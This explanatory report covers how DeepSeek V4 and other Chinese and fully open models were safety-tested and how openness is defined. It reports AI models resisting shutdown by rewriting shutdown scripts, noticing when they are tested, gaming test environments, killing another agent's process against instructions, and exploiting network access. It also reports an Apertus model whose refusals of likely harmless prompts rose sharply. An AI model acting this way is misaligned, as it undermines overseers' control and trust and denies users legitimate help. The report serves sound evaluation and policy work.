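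DeepSeek is fairly open about how it tested V4's abilities. For example, it gives the prompts for its mathematics tests and explains step by step how it calculated the model's rating in programming contests. Outsiders cannot repeat some of the results, such as those on 30 programming tasks from its own engineers' work. DeepSeek estimated that V4-Pro was three to six months behind the best models in reasoning. AI Central notes that a week after the release, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation estimated the overall gap at about eight months, using tests that are not public.

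Neither the technical report nor the model card has a section on dangerous capabilities or safeguards. DeepSeek may have tested both privately, but people deciding in April whether to build on V4 had no published safety results from the company.

### A test that DeepSeek paid for

An outside firm, the Beijing safety consultancy Concordia AI, published results on 25 November, according to Stan's *DeepSeek tests whether V4 Pro could escape control* (2026). Concordia's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) covers an updated version of V4-Pro whose name dates it to 13 August. The assessment came out about three and a half months after that date and seven months after V4's first release.

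DeepSeek commissioned the work, but Concordia designed the tests, ran them and interpreted the results. DeepSeek could not review, change or block the findings, and the two agreed the fee in advance so that it did not depend on what Concordia found. These terms remove the most obvious ways for a client to influence a report. But DeepSeek still chose the evaluator and decided when to ask for a test, and an evaluator that wants more such work has some reason to stay on good terms with developers.

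Concordia tested V4 Pro 0813 only through an API, which lets software send the model requests and receive its answers. It ran the tests with and without guardrails (extra protections around the model) and compared the model with four others: the April version of V4-Pro, Z.ai's GLM 5.3, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In all five risk areas, V4 Pro 0813 had weaker dangerous capabilities than the best closed and open models.

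- **Cyberattacks:** The model can help people find and exploit weaknesses in software, but it can't carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself.
- **Biology:** It beats human experts' or other human baselines on some tests and could make certain laboratory knowledge easier to obtain.
- **Chemistry:** It knows a lot but is behind the strongest models on difficult reasoning and on hazardous compounds.
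- **Manipulation:** Its attempts at covert manipulation are easier to spot than its predecessor's. It avoids harmful persuasion much more often than before, though still less often than the other models.
- **Loss of control:** It has little ability to copy itself, improve itself or act secretly over long periods. Without guardrails, however, it rewrote shutdown scripts to avoid being switched off in 40% of the relevant cases. With guardrails, the figure was 12%.

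The comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol was already out of date because OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra in September. This probably doesn't affect the main finding on capabilities much, since a stronger rival would only widen the gap.

Concordia AI stresses that a less capable model can still be risky to deploy if its safeguards are weak. When the testers used jailbreaks that adapted to the model's responses, its safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100, depending on the area. Guardrails restored 18.2 to 47.3 points. Stan reports that FAR.AI, an American research group, had also found V4-Pro's built-in safeguards brittle in earlier work.

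It therefore matters which version of the product someone is using. A customer of a guarded service is close to the 12% condition, while a person who runs the downloaded weights alone is closer to the 40% one. Testing through an API also can't show how easily someone could remove the model's protections by retraining it, a risk DeepSeek named in the R1 paper. Such a test would have been possible, because anyone can download the weights.

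Concordia warns that the model often showed signs of recognising that it was being tested, particularly in the tests of shutdown resistance and of misbehaviour by AI agents. This could have made it behave better than usual, or it might have treated an artificial scenario as a puzzle and interfered with a script it would otherwise leave alone. The 40% shutdown result is good evidence that the model can resist shutdown, but a poor estimate of how often it would in practice.

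Concordia also saw the model try to take shortcuts on tasks by searching for the answers or exploiting weaknesses in the test environment. It checked its test records for these shortcuts, which could have inflated some capability scores, and found few.

The assessment came too late to affect DeepSeek's decision to release the model, but it can help people choosing a model now and gives DeepSeek a baseline for later versions. Testing before release is possible for Chinese developers too. According to Stan, Tencent had two outside firms test its Hy4 model before launch that same month.

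### A test that DeepSeek did not pay for

Fangcun AI, one of the firms that tested Hy4, also tested DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash-1017 without being asked to. This model is smaller and newer than the one Concordia studied. Fangcun is based in Beijing, and its core members come from Tsinghua University. According to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests*, Fangcun received no money, free computing or special access from DeepSeek.

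| | Concordia AI | Fangcun AI |
|---|---|---|
| Model | V4 Pro 0813 | V4.1 Flash-1017 |
| Payment from DeepSeek | Yes, a fee agreed in advance | None |
| Access | API, with and without guardrails | Public API |
| Scope | Five areas of severe risk, and jailbreaks | 34 evaluations of how the model behaves as an agent |
| Interference with shutdown | 40% of relevant cases without guardrails | 39% of tests with a warning of imminent shutdown |
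| Effect of an added measure | 12% with guardrails | 2% with an instruction to allow shutdown |

The close match between the 40% and 39% figures may be a coincidence, because the models and test conditions were different. The lower figures are even less comparable, since Concordia's 12% reflects the effect of guardrails and Fangcun's 2% reflects the effect of giving the model a clear instruction. Fangcun's result is encouraging for developers who include such an instruction, but many may not think to do so.

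The paid and unpaid evaluators still reached similar broad conclusions. Both found that the newer model was safer than earlier versions of V4, sometimes resisted shutdown, and often seemed to recognise when it was being tested. This is some reason to think that being paid by DeepSeek did not lead Concordia to soften its findings, though two studies of different models can't prove it.

Fangcun also found that, in a longer task, the model stopped another AI agent's program to free up memory, despite instructions not to interfere. Fangcun's researchers concluded that the model's "drive to finish the job can still override caution". For someone who uses the model as an agent, this result may be more relevant than a test about shutdown, because programs on a shared computer often compete for memory.

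Fangcun ran its tests between 4 and 25 October. They began before the model's release on 17 October, presumably because they included the older versions that Fangcun used for comparison. Fangcun's work shows that a small group can test a new DeepSeek model within days, without the company's help. People adopted the model even faster. The Straits Times reports that in the week after its release, V4.1 Flash was the most-used model on OpenRouter, a platform that gives developers access to many models, and processed about 33.6 trillion tokens there. That is more text than DeepSeek used to pretrain V4-Pro.

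## Counting safety disclosures in 857 Chinese releases

Like DeepSeek, other large Chinese developers commonly release models without safety results. SemiAnalysis, a technology research firm in California, looked for published safety results on 857 models that nine Chinese companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. SemiAnalysis found results for 31 models (3.6%), according to a Reuters story in The Indian Express. Only nine models (1.1%) had results by their release date. The percentages would probably be higher for the companies' main models alone, and SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figure for US developers.

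### What SemiAnalysis counted

SemiAnalysis searched the model cards, launch notes and technical reports for releases from nine companies: Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot AI, StepFun, Tencent and Z.ai. The news site Arab 48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026) divides the releases into 741 models meant for products and 116 research models.

A release counted if one of these documents gave a number or a substantive conclusion about that specific model. The result could concern harmful output, toxicity, jailbreaks, privacy, refusals or dangerous capabilities. General claims did not count. DeepSeek, for example, states in a public document on its training that it runs safety evaluations and simulated attacks, but that statement alone would not qualify a release. SemiAnalysis also did not count a flagship model's results toward the model's other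 sizes and versions.

In *Дешевле, злее и без соплей*, an article on the Russian site SecurityLab, Antipov (2026) adds that the results for 16 models came after their release. The median delay was 42 days and the longest was 349.

| Safety results | Releases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Published by launch day | 9 | 1.1% |
| Published after launch | 16 | 1.9% |
| Published, timing not reported | 6 | 0.7% |
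| No disclosure found | 813 | 94.9% |
| Unexplained | 13 | 1.5% |

The news reports don't explain the 13 releases left over. They may be models with some safety information that did not meet the standard, such as a result that SemiAnalysis could not link to one version. Counting all 13 would raise the total only to 44 releases, or 5.1%.

The nine documents available at launch were also limited. Four covered how the model behaves, and only three reported tests of whether it could help with cyberattacks or biological threats. The document for Z.ai's GLM-5.3 came closest to a dangerous-capability evaluation. Antipov singles out reasoning models, 93% of which had no published results, slightly better than the average for all releases. The missing results matter more for these models because they are advancing fastest.

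### Small versions, research models and flagships

One family of models can include many releases. Tencent released a preview of Hy4 on 28 August 2026, the full Hy4 on 4 November and a smaller model, Hy4 flash, on 17 November. A company that published a thorough safety report on its largest model and then released seven smaller versions without one would score 12.5%, while a company that published the same report and released only the large model would score 100%. SemiAnalysis warned against using its percentages to rank the companies, because they name and divide their models differently.

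Developers still have reason to test each version, because making a model smaller or retraining it can weaken its refusals, so the flagship's results may not apply. But smaller models usually have weaker dangerous capabilities, so a missing biology test is less worrying for a model that runs on a phone than for a flagship.

Even if all 31 disclosures were for product models, removing the 116 research models would raise the share only to 4.2%. The long period may matter more, because it starts in 2021, before Meta introduced system cards and two years before OpenAI published one for GPT-4. Early releases in other countries lacked such documents too.

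Counting only flagships could change the figure much more. Assuming all nine launch-day results were for flagships, the share would be 50% if the companies had released two flagships each, 20% if five each, and 10% if ten each. DeepSeek has released at least three since December 2024. The share for flagships could therefore be many times higher than 1.1% but still well below half.

### Would US companies do better?

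A fair comparison would define a release the same way for both countries, cover the same years, and report flagships separately from small and experimental models. It would also need similar kinds of companies, since comparing every Alibaba model with only OpenAI's best-known ones would favour OpenAI.

US companies would lose some credit under the strict rule too. Google based most of its assessment of severe risks from Gemini 3.5 Flash on tests of another model, and published its model card after launch. The table below applies the launch-day test to eleven well-known releases.

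| Release | Country | Safety results at public release |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | US | No, the first card came the next month |
| Grok 4 | US | No, the card came at least 34 days later |
| Grok 4.6 | US | Yes, or within five days |
| GPT-6 Astra | US | Yes |
| Gemini 4 Argon | US | Yes |
| DeepSeek-V3 | China | No |
| DeepSeek-R1 | China | No, results came eight months later |
| Qwen 3 | China | No points for risks in the Stanford index |
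| DeepSeek-V4 | China | No |
| GLM-5.3 | China | Yes |
| Hy4 | China | Brief conclusions, with a fuller report to follow |

The US releases do better, but by much less than comparing GPT-6 Astra's long system card with the 1.1% figure would suggest. The sample is small and uneven. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 are well known partly because critics complained about their missing reports, so the table may make US companies look worse than they are. In both countries, the releases with prompt safety results are from the second half of 2026.

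The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) grades American and Chinese developers by the same criteria. For risk assessment, it gave Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C+, Meta a D+ and xAI a D−. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai all got an F, as did France's Mistral. The grades predate the latest Chinese releases.

SemiAnalysis also reported that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with published tests covering cyberattacks, biology and loss of control. This finding doesn't depend on the number of small models, because one report covering these areas would have disproved it. OpenAI, Google and Meta have all published tests in all three. Concordia AI covered them for DeepSeek V4 in November, but this was after the model's release and after the count ended.

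### More detail on engineering

Chinese companies are often more open about how they build their models. In the Stanford index, Alibaba scored far higher than OpenAI on model information but earned nothing for risks or safeguards. Moonshot's Kimi K3, an open-weight model released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026). Tencent reports that its Hy4 preview has 770 billion weights, of which 49 billion are active, and that Hy4 flash has 224 billion, of which 12 billion are active. It also names the main features of Hy4 flash's architecture and reports that reinforcement learning halved the average amount of text the model produces per task.

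This openness has a commercial purpose. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) argues that Chinese companies, following close behind the leaders, gained trust and worldwide users by publishing their weights and architectures. Poor safety results are less likely to attract users, because engineers can reuse a more efficient design, while a high jailbreak rate mostly gives customers a reason to choose another model.

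Some safety information appears in the engineering papers instead. For *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity*, Colville, an analyst at the Australian policy institute ASPI, looked through them for security incidents. In some cases, AI agents had exploited network access that their test environments allowed, or crashed the company's own infrastructure. None of the papers reported an agent escaping from a properly secured environment or causing an incident in another organisation's systems.

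Colville also cites a June paper in which Alibaba's Qwen team concluded that reward hacking is an "inevitable consequence" of continued training towards an imperfect objective. The paper would not count as a disclosure in SemiAnalysis's study because it is about reward hacking in general, and a customer couldn't use it to find out how often a particular Qwen model hacks its reward.

### What Chinese companies must tell the state

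China does require AI companies to report on safety, mainly to regulators. Before launching a generative AI service with "public opinion attributes or social mobilization capabilities", a company must file with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. ChinaTalk's *Making Money in Chinese AI Safety* lists the main requirements:

- A safety assessment of more than 100 pages, covering the sources of the training data and the company's security measures
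- A list of at least 10,000 blocked keywords in 31 risk categories, including political sensitivity, violence and discrimination
- Acceptable answers to sensitive questions, which can mean testing the model on 20,000 to 70,000 of them and checking that it doesn't refuse too many ordinary requests

A student start-up faces the same requirements as Alibaba. There have been more than 6,000 filings, and the public can see which companies have been approved. DeepSeek has three filings, and if they meet the requirements, the CAC has information on the sources of DeepSeek's training data that the company has never made public.

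The duty to file depends on what a service does for the public, not on how capable the underlying model is. A national safety standard supports the filing and testing process and is aimed mainly at the same kinds of services. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has translated the standard into English.

The CAC may still learn little about severe risks. In ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*, Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, explains that companies held back models for three to six months in 2023 while regulators worked out the first approvals. The process has since become more like registration. Companies still have to submit many tests, but they spend the overwhelming majority of their testing effort on political and social content. A model could pass all of these tests and still be good at breaking into computer networks.

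Other rules send different information to different people:

| Arrangement | Binding? | Who gets the information |
|---|---|---|
| Filing with the CAC | Yes | The regulator; the public sees who has registered |
| Labels on AI-generated content | Yes | People who see the content |
| Reports of serious cybersecurity incidents | Yes | The authorities |
| AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 | No | Nobody in particular, as it is guidance on risks |
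| The Seoul commitments | No | The public, with exceptions for sensitive information |

In December 2025, reviewers for the Future of Life Institute praised the labelling and incident-reporting rules. Labels show that a machine made a picture or text, but not how the developer tested the model. Incident reports would be more useful to researchers, but Colville notes that the 2025 rules don't require companies to publish them. The US has no comprehensive federal requirement to publish them either, though OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed their recent incidents without one.

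State rules can also reduce what a company publishes. Z.ai kept a public list of software vulnerabilities that GLM-5.3 had found, and claimed they were all already public. It later removed the list, and now says on its website that future findings will go through state vulnerability databases. Limiting the release of unpatched vulnerabilities is sensible, but the list had also given outsiders evidence of what the model could do.

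The Framework, which a national standards committee published on 14 September 2026, addresses the risks that the filing process mostly leaves out. It warns about models that improve themselves, deceive evaluators, hide their abilities or acquire computer access without permission. But according to SemiAnalysis, it imposes no duties linked to a model's capabilities. Developers can ignore it, or follow it without publishing a test.

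Of the nine companies in the study, Z.ai signed the Seoul commitments in 2024 under its former name, Zhipu AI. Its launch-day report also came closest to a dangerous-capability evaluation, though one example can't show that the commitments were the reason.

In July 2025, CAICT, a Chinese government research institute, published evaluations of 15 models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu and rated nine of them medium risk. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* reports that some of CAICT's tests have found high risks, but that most of the published results are anonymised, so readers often can't tell which models they refer to.

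China's counterpart to the UK AI Security Institute has had a different role. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) explained in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* that, as of June 2025, it mainly represented China in international discussions and did not appear to be set up to test frontier models at home. Its work may have expanded since.

Chinese regulators therefore know more than the public, but they may not have a full set of dangerous-capability results. Much of what companies send them concerns what a chatbot might write about politics.

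### Hy4 and other changes since the count

Tencent gave more safety information than usual when it launched Hy4 seven weeks after the count ended. Sunil and Baptista report in *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data* that the company trained Hy4 on defensive security work, such as finding and fixing software flaws, but left out material on building hacking tools and breaking into systems.

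This kind of safeguard is well suited to an open-weight model because gaps in the model's knowledge remain when people download the weights, unlike a filter on Tencent's servers. Someone with the right data could still fill those gaps by further training. Leaving out attack material may also limit the model less than Tencent hopes, because finding flaws and attacking them require many of the same skills.

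Tencent's specialists concluded that Hy4 posed no higher risk of helping people break into software and could not meaningfully help with harmful biological experiments. The statement about biology might count as a disclosure under SemiAnalysis's rule, which accepts a substantive conclusion without a score. Outsiders need the methods and results to judge that statement. Tencent promised to publish system cards with the weights "in the coming days".

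Moonshot also limited the offensive cyber capabilities of its newest model in October. That month, Tencent responded to a report that agents linked to its cloud service had sought information from Alibaba's map service. Tencent disclosed that agents it used to test other companies' models had browsed the web in unintended ways, and said it had found no evidence of deliberate targeting. Chinese companies can evidently discuss such incidents in public, though in this case outside researchers had identified the activity.

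### Are Chinese developers becoming less open?

Some Chinese companies seem to be getting more cautious about releasing weights. Tencent (2026) released the Hy4 preview with its weights in August. In November it released the full model without the weights, which were to follow. It also released Hy4 flash without weights, and planned to release them but gave no date. Z.ai also released GLM-5.3 in stages, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*. Delaying the weights can improve safety because outsiders can test the model through an API before the company gives out copies it cannot recall.

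The retreat from open releases is far from general. Baidu released its Ernie 4.5 models openly in June 2025, although its chief executive had long argued for closed ones. The Decoder's *China captured the global lead in open-weight AI development during 2025* attributes the change to competition from successful open models. President Xi Jinping encouraged open-source AI in a speech the day after Kimi K3's release, but also warned about the technology. The Wire China argued later that month that limits on open releases might now be necessary.

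On 16 October 2026, the Chinese government proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to its list of banned and restricted exports. Of the 40, 14 would be banned and 26 would need a licence. National Law Review's *China’s Proposed Biopharma and AI Technology Export Controls* (2026) explains that the proposals separate underlying capabilities, such as model weights, from the products and services built on them. Public comments were due by 15 November.

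AsiaOne reported in October 2026, in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*, that the draft export rules exempt technology already made public through open-source releases or papers. DeepSeek's published methods would therefore remain free to use abroad. The draft also does not cover access through websites, apps and APIs, and it simplifies licensing for open-source exports.

The exemption gives companies a reason to publish their methods early, because a technique described in a paper would no longer be controlled. New weights are a harder case, since they are not public until the company releases them. If that first release counts as an export of a listed technology, the company may need a licence, even if it is easier to get than an ordinary one. Concordia AI nevertheless concluded in its newsletter that the controls are "not the end of open weight".

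Companies already have to register exports of the listed technologies while the government decides on the final rules. The triggers include selling or licensing a technology abroad and transferring control of it to a foreign owner. ChinaTalk says no earlier revision of the list came with such a system, and suggests that officials want better data before they decide what to license. The information will go to the government, as with the CAC filings, and none of the registration triggers requires a developer to publish a safety test.

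## Fully open models and the definitions of openness

A few universities and nonprofits go further than open-weight developers such as DeepSeek and release fully open models, which include the training data and code as well as the weights. Two of the best known are Apertus, from Switzerland, and Olmo, from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit in Seattle.

### What comes with Apertus and Olmo

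The Swiss universities ETH Zurich and EPFL released Apertus 1.5 with the national supercomputing centre, CSCS, on 24 July 2026 (CSCS, 2026). The technical report, *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026), followed in October.

The largest current Olmo models belong to the Olmo 3 family, which Ai2 released in November 2025 and updated to version 3.1 that December. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, describe the release as the entire "model flow", meaning every stage, checkpoint, data point and dependency they used. (A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved partway through training.)

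| | Apertus 1.5 | Olmo 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Sizes | 8 and 70 billion weights | 7 and 32 billion weights |
| Final weights | Yes, after accepting a usage policy | Yes |
| Checkpoints | From the major stages | From every stage |
| Training data | Public datasets, listed with versions and licences, plus the post-training data | Yes |
| Training code | Yes | Yes |
| Logs | Results of small data experiments | Logs of the training runs |
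| Evaluations | Scores, settings and code | Scores and a public test suite |
| Other | A charter of the values behind the model's behaviour | Versions trained by reinforcement learning alone |

With this material, outsiders can answer questions that no system card covers, such as whether Apertus was trained on a particular website. The developers left out sites whose owners had objected in robots.txt, a file that tells automated programs which pages to avoid. They applied these objections retroactively, so they also removed copies of the pages from earlier years. The European Open Source AI Index links to the lists of blocked domains for the first version of Apertus. A website's owner can look for the site in those lists and then search the datasets for its address. DeepSeek names no websites, so the owner can't check whether V4 was trained on the site.

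Xu and colleagues document gaps in the check. Some image collections record where a picture was stored but not the page it appeared on, so the team could not apply the page owner's objection. Under the rule, a site also counts as consenting if the team has no record of an objection. In MINT-1T, a large collection of web pages with images, excluding the sites known to have objected removed about 2% of the material. Keeping only sites in the team's database of robots.txt files would have removed about 96%, because the team had no record of the owners' wishes for most of the collection.

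Olmo's data lets users trace an answer back to training text. Ai2 advertises "full traceability back to training data" in *Olmo 3*, the post announcing the models. The basic method is to search the training data for an exact run of words from the model's answer. If a long, unusual sentence appears in one document, the model has probably memorised it. A match on a short or common phrase is weak evidence of this, and the search misses paraphrases.

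The same kind of search measures train-test overlap. Suppose 40 of a benchmark's 500 questions are in the training data, an overlap of 8%. A model that answers 300 questions correctly scores 60%. If 38 of those correct answers were to questions in the training data, the model answered 262 of the other 460 correctly, a score of 57%.

Ai2 reports that independent researchers have used its open material to find unintended behaviours, gaps in medical knowledge and reuse of human-written text, and to trace the origins of a model's reasoning. Its newest release, from 30 November 2026, is designed for such studies. *Introducing Olmicro* describes five small models, with 275 million to 2.7 billion weights, and 1,707 checkpoints. Researchers can test successive checkpoints to see when a skill appeared, or resume training from one with different data.

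### Four definitions of openness

**The Open Source AI Definition.** The Open Source Initiative (OSI), which has long maintained the standard definition of open-source software, published version 1.0 of its AI definition, a pass-or-fail standard, in October 2024. It requires that people be free to use, study, modify and share a system (InfoQ, *OSI Releases New Definition for Open Source AI*, 2024). The developer must provide the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and "data information", which means enough detail about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. The developer doesn't have to release the data itself, but must describe all of it, including any it can't share, and say where others can get the data that is available to them.

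**The Model Openness Framework.** This scheme divides a release into 17 components, such as the data card and the training code. As SciLifeLab (2025), a Swedish research centre, explains, each component counts as open only if it has an open licence. Generative AI Commons, the group behind the framework, sets out three cumulative classes:

- Class III, Open Model: the architecture, final weights, a technical report or paper, evaluation results, a model card and a data card
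- Class II, Open Tooling: also the code for training, running and evaluating the model, and the evaluation data
- Class I, Open Science: also a research paper, the training datasets, the code that prepared them and intermediate checkpoints

The latest revision of *The Model Openness Framework* is from 18 October 2024.

Dingemanse and Liesenfeld (2025) argue that openness comes in degrees and has several parts, so labelling a model simply open or not open is misleading. Their European Open Source AI Index ranks models on 14 criteria for availability, documentation and access, including the data and weights of both the original and the finished model, a peer-reviewed paper, and OSI-approved licences. The current ranking is from 27 August 2026.

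**The Artificial Analysis Openness Index.** The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis (2025) launched this index in December 2025. The index awards up to 3 points for each of six things: access to the weights, the licence for the weights, access to the data, the licence for the data, disclosure of methods, and training code. Each data score is the average of the scores for pretraining and post-training data. The index converts the total, out of 18, to a scale of 0 to 100.

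Olmo 3 gets full marks for everything except the licence on its data, which earns 1 point because anyone who uses the data must credit the source. Its total is 16 of 18 points, or 89%. The first version of Apertus also scores 89%, and no model scores higher.

### The same models under each definition

Olmo is the better example of a fully open model because both indexes include grades for Olmo 3, while their entries for Apertus are for version 1.0. The graders themselves assigned Olmo's score of 89 and the European results. The other entries come from applying each scheme's rules to what the developers have disclosed.

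| | Olmo 3 32B | DeepSeek-V4 | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Source AI Definition | Meets it | Does not | Does not | Does not |
| Model Openness Framework | Class I | Just short of Class III | No class | No class |
| European index | 4th | Not listed; V3.2 is in the lower half | Near the bottom | Not listed |
| Artificial Analysis | 89 | About 44 to 56 | About 39 to 44 | 6 |

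DeepSeek-V4 fails the OSI's definition because DeepSeek describes its data only in broad categories and has not released the full training code. The Model Openness Framework requires less at its lowest level, where V4 lacks only a proper data card. Artificial Analysis gives V4 about half marks because it scores availability separately. Downloadable weights earn 3 points, and a licence without meaningful limits would earn 3 more, regardless of what the developer withholds about the data.

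The weights of **Llama 3.3** don't count as open under the OSI's definition or the framework, because Meta's licence requires attribution and makes the largest technology companies ask for permission. Capacity Media's *Show Your Training Data* adds that Meta has not disclosed its choice of data sources. Artificial Analysis still gives the licence 1 point and Llama 3.3 another for partial information on data, a category in which DeepSeek-V3.2 got none. The two models' scores are therefore close, but the European index puts them nearly 40 places apart, probably because it gives DeepSeek credit for its licence and papers. Dingemanse and Liesenfeld write that very little about Llama is open apart from the weights, "the most inscrutable component".

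Artificial Analysis gives GPT-6 Astra 1 point out of 18 for being available through an API that hides some of its reasoning. Its absence from the European index is unrelated to its grade. The index can add a model because its provider calls it open, and OpenAI does not call Astra open. Lumo, an assistant from the Swiss company Proton, was added on that ground and came last.

The schemes also differ in how they treat data that can't be published. Suppose a hospital trains a model on patient records, releases the weights and all its code, and describes the records in detail without sharing them. The model could meet the OSI's definition, but it could not get beyond Class II of the framework, and it would lose marks on data in the European index. Artificial Analysis would give it about 13 points, which converts to 72 out of 100.

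Apertus's weights have the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, but anyone who downloads version 1.5 must also accept an acceptable-use policy and share a username and email address, according to the Swiss AI Initiative's *Apertus v1.5 8B*. If the policy restricts how people may use the model, it could conflict with a strict reading of the OSI's definition, which allows use for any purpose without asking permission.

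None of the four schemes specifically requires tests for dangerous capabilities or evidence about safeguards. Astra's long system card barely affects its score, and Olmo would get 89 even with no safety tests. The schemes also don't measure the same things as the Stanford index. IBM came first in that index with 95, but its Granite model is in the lower half of the European ranking.

### The dispute over training data

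The OSI's decision not to require the data was the most debated part of its definition, according to Tech Brew's *A new definition of open source AI could clarify an industry debate* (2024). Critics quoted by Techzine's *Open-source definition of AI is here, but data remains point of discussion* argue that a model can't be fully reproducible, transparent or secure unless its data is public. The European Open Source AI Index takes the same position. Ai2's *Open by design* (2026) argues that without the weights, data and methods, researchers are left "studying a black box".

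A mistake by the Apertus team supports the case for releasing training data and code. The team had to throw away its first training run for the smaller 1.5 model, partly because high-quality English web text, mathematics and code were missing from the data. The files were scattered across personal directories, and the program that started the run found only some of them. An honest description of the data, written from the team's plan, would have been wrong. Outsiders can look for this kind of error in the released datasets and code, whereas they would have to take a description on trust.

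The OSI's case against requiring developers to release all their training data is mostly legal. *Explaining the concept of Data information* points out that datasets can be subject to privacy law, copyright, database rights, patents and trade secrets, which vary between countries. A developer may be allowed to train on a text in one country but not to distribute copies of it worldwide. *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0* warns that requiring all the data would confine open-source AI to a tiny niche of systems trained on open data, while closed competitors used everything else. Stefano Maffulli, then the OSI's executive director, called version 1.0 "a starting point" in a statement quoted by BigDATAwire (2024).

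Supporters of open data can reply by pointing to Apertus and Olmo. Apertus has 70 billion weights and was trained only on openly available data, excluding material limited to noncommercial or research use. The law therefore doesn't prevent every developer from releasing a large model with its data. Developers can also release part of their data. Artificial Analysis gives one of Nvidia's Nemotron models a score of 83, crediting Nvidia with describing the full data mix and sharing a substantial part of the data.

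Supporters of the OSI's position reasonably respond that this approach weakens the model. The hospital in the earlier example, for instance, has no open substitute for its patients' records. Leslie Teo of AI Singapore, which built a Southeast Asian model on Apertus partly because its data is known, accepts the point. *Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* (Ibrahim, 2026) reports Teo's view that being truly open source means giving up some data and that "this has consequences on performance and general capabilities".

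The two sides want openness for partly different purposes. A good description of the training data may be enough for someone who wants to build a similar model, but not for someone investigating this particular model, who may need to know whether the data included a specific test question or one person's medical history. The OSI's definition serves people building similar models much better than people investigating an existing one.

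A graded scheme can record this difference without settling who can use the term "open source". Peter Zaitsev, founder of the database company Percona, said in ITPro's *New definition of open source AI is “flawed”, experts say* that the OSI should have helped define a spectrum. But a clear minimum is also useful. Open Future's *The Open Source AI Definition is a step forward in defining openness* (2024) argues that the definition is valuable mainly because it states clearly what is not open source, which makes it harder for companies to use the label loosely.

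Ai2 supports a partial compromise with its FlexOlmo design, which lets organisations contribute to a shared model without pooling sensitive data. Ai2 reports that a Danish project is building on it. A model built this way could use data whose owners would never publish it, but outsiders could not inspect that part of the training.

### How far behind are they?

Apertus is well behind the frontier. Federico Magnolfi of Artificialy, a Swiss company that uses it, estimated that the first version was about two years behind the best US models when it came out. Version 1.5 is closer but still behind. With thinking mode on, the 70-billion-weight model solved 26.7% of the problems in the AIME 2024 mathematics contest. DeepSeek's R1-Zero had reached 77.9% on the same contest by January 2025, although the test settings may differ. On Global-MMLU, a multilingual knowledge test, Apertus scored 66.5%,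 while Google's open-weight Gemma 4 scored 84.7% with less than half as many weights.

The smaller Apertus does better in its specialities. Xu and colleagues found that it followed instructions better than every model they compared it with, including open-weight ones. They also asked bilingual people to rate translations from German into Sursilvan, a variety of Romansh. Apertus's translations averaged 77 out of 100, while those by EuroLLM, a European model nearly three times its size, averaged 3.5.

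The released token counts allow the usual estimate of training compute. The larger Apertus has seen 17 trillion tokens over its two versions, so the total is roughly

6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (17 × 10¹²) ≈ 7.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

That is more than twice the estimate for DeepSeek-V3 and about three-quarters of the estimate for V4-Pro's pretraining, so a shortage of compute can't fully explain why Apertus trails DeepSeek. DeepSeek's mixture-of-experts design uses compute more efficiently, and differences in data and post-training probably matter too. No similar comparison with OpenAI or Anthropic is possible.

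Compute is still a constraint. Xu and colleagues gave the larger model only half the additional training they had planned, to free the supercomputer for their next project. Imanol Schlag, one of the project's leaders, says in EPFL's *Apertus 1.5* (2026) that it "is not about competing with frontier models from private companies". Ai2 has $152 million from the US National Science Foundation and Nvidia for open AI infrastructure. It has also released training software for mixture-of-experts models with up to trillions of weights, and is using the software for the next generation of Olmo, according to Wiggers's *Introducing Olmo-core 3* (2026).

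### Safety testing of fully open models

Because anyone can download an open-weight model and retrain it to stop refusing requests, the Apertus team made versions of its models without refusals and tested whether they could help a malicious user. Concordia AI tested DeepSeek V4 through an API, which did not allow this kind of test.

The unrestricted versions produced realistic-looking recipes for weapons such as explosives and poisons. The testers judged that none was complete enough to follow at home and none went beyond what is already on the web. Three Swiss organisations also had access before release. Orange Cyberdefense tested hacking ability, the government's Spiez Laboratory tested knowledge of weapons, and the defence ministry's Cyber-Defence Campus assessed the overall risk. Orange Cyberdefense found the models of limited use for attacks and significantly weaker than other common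 open-weight models.

These tests have important limits:

- **Scope:** The weapons scenario left out making biological and nuclear weapons, because of the equipment and materials they require. The team considered such tests less important for medium-sized models than for frontier ones.
- **Languages:** The developers trained Apertus on more than 1,000 languages, but ran the manual tests in only five. In Serbian, which they chose as the low-resource language, the model refused fewer weapons requests and did not consistently warn about harmful health advice.
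- **Detail:** For the manual tests, the report gives conclusions but not the number of cases or the success rates, so outsiders can't repeat them as they can the benchmarks.
- **Timing:** The detailed results came out in October, more than two months after the weights.

The safety training also made the smaller model refuse more often. On a difficult set of prompts designed to detect unnecessary refusals, its refusal rate rose from 3.6% after the first stage of post-training to 81.5% in the released version. Some of those prompts deserve a refusal, but the increase suggests that the model now refuses many harmless requests too. The team published results and downloadable checkpoints for each stage, so readers can see when the increase happened and investigate it.

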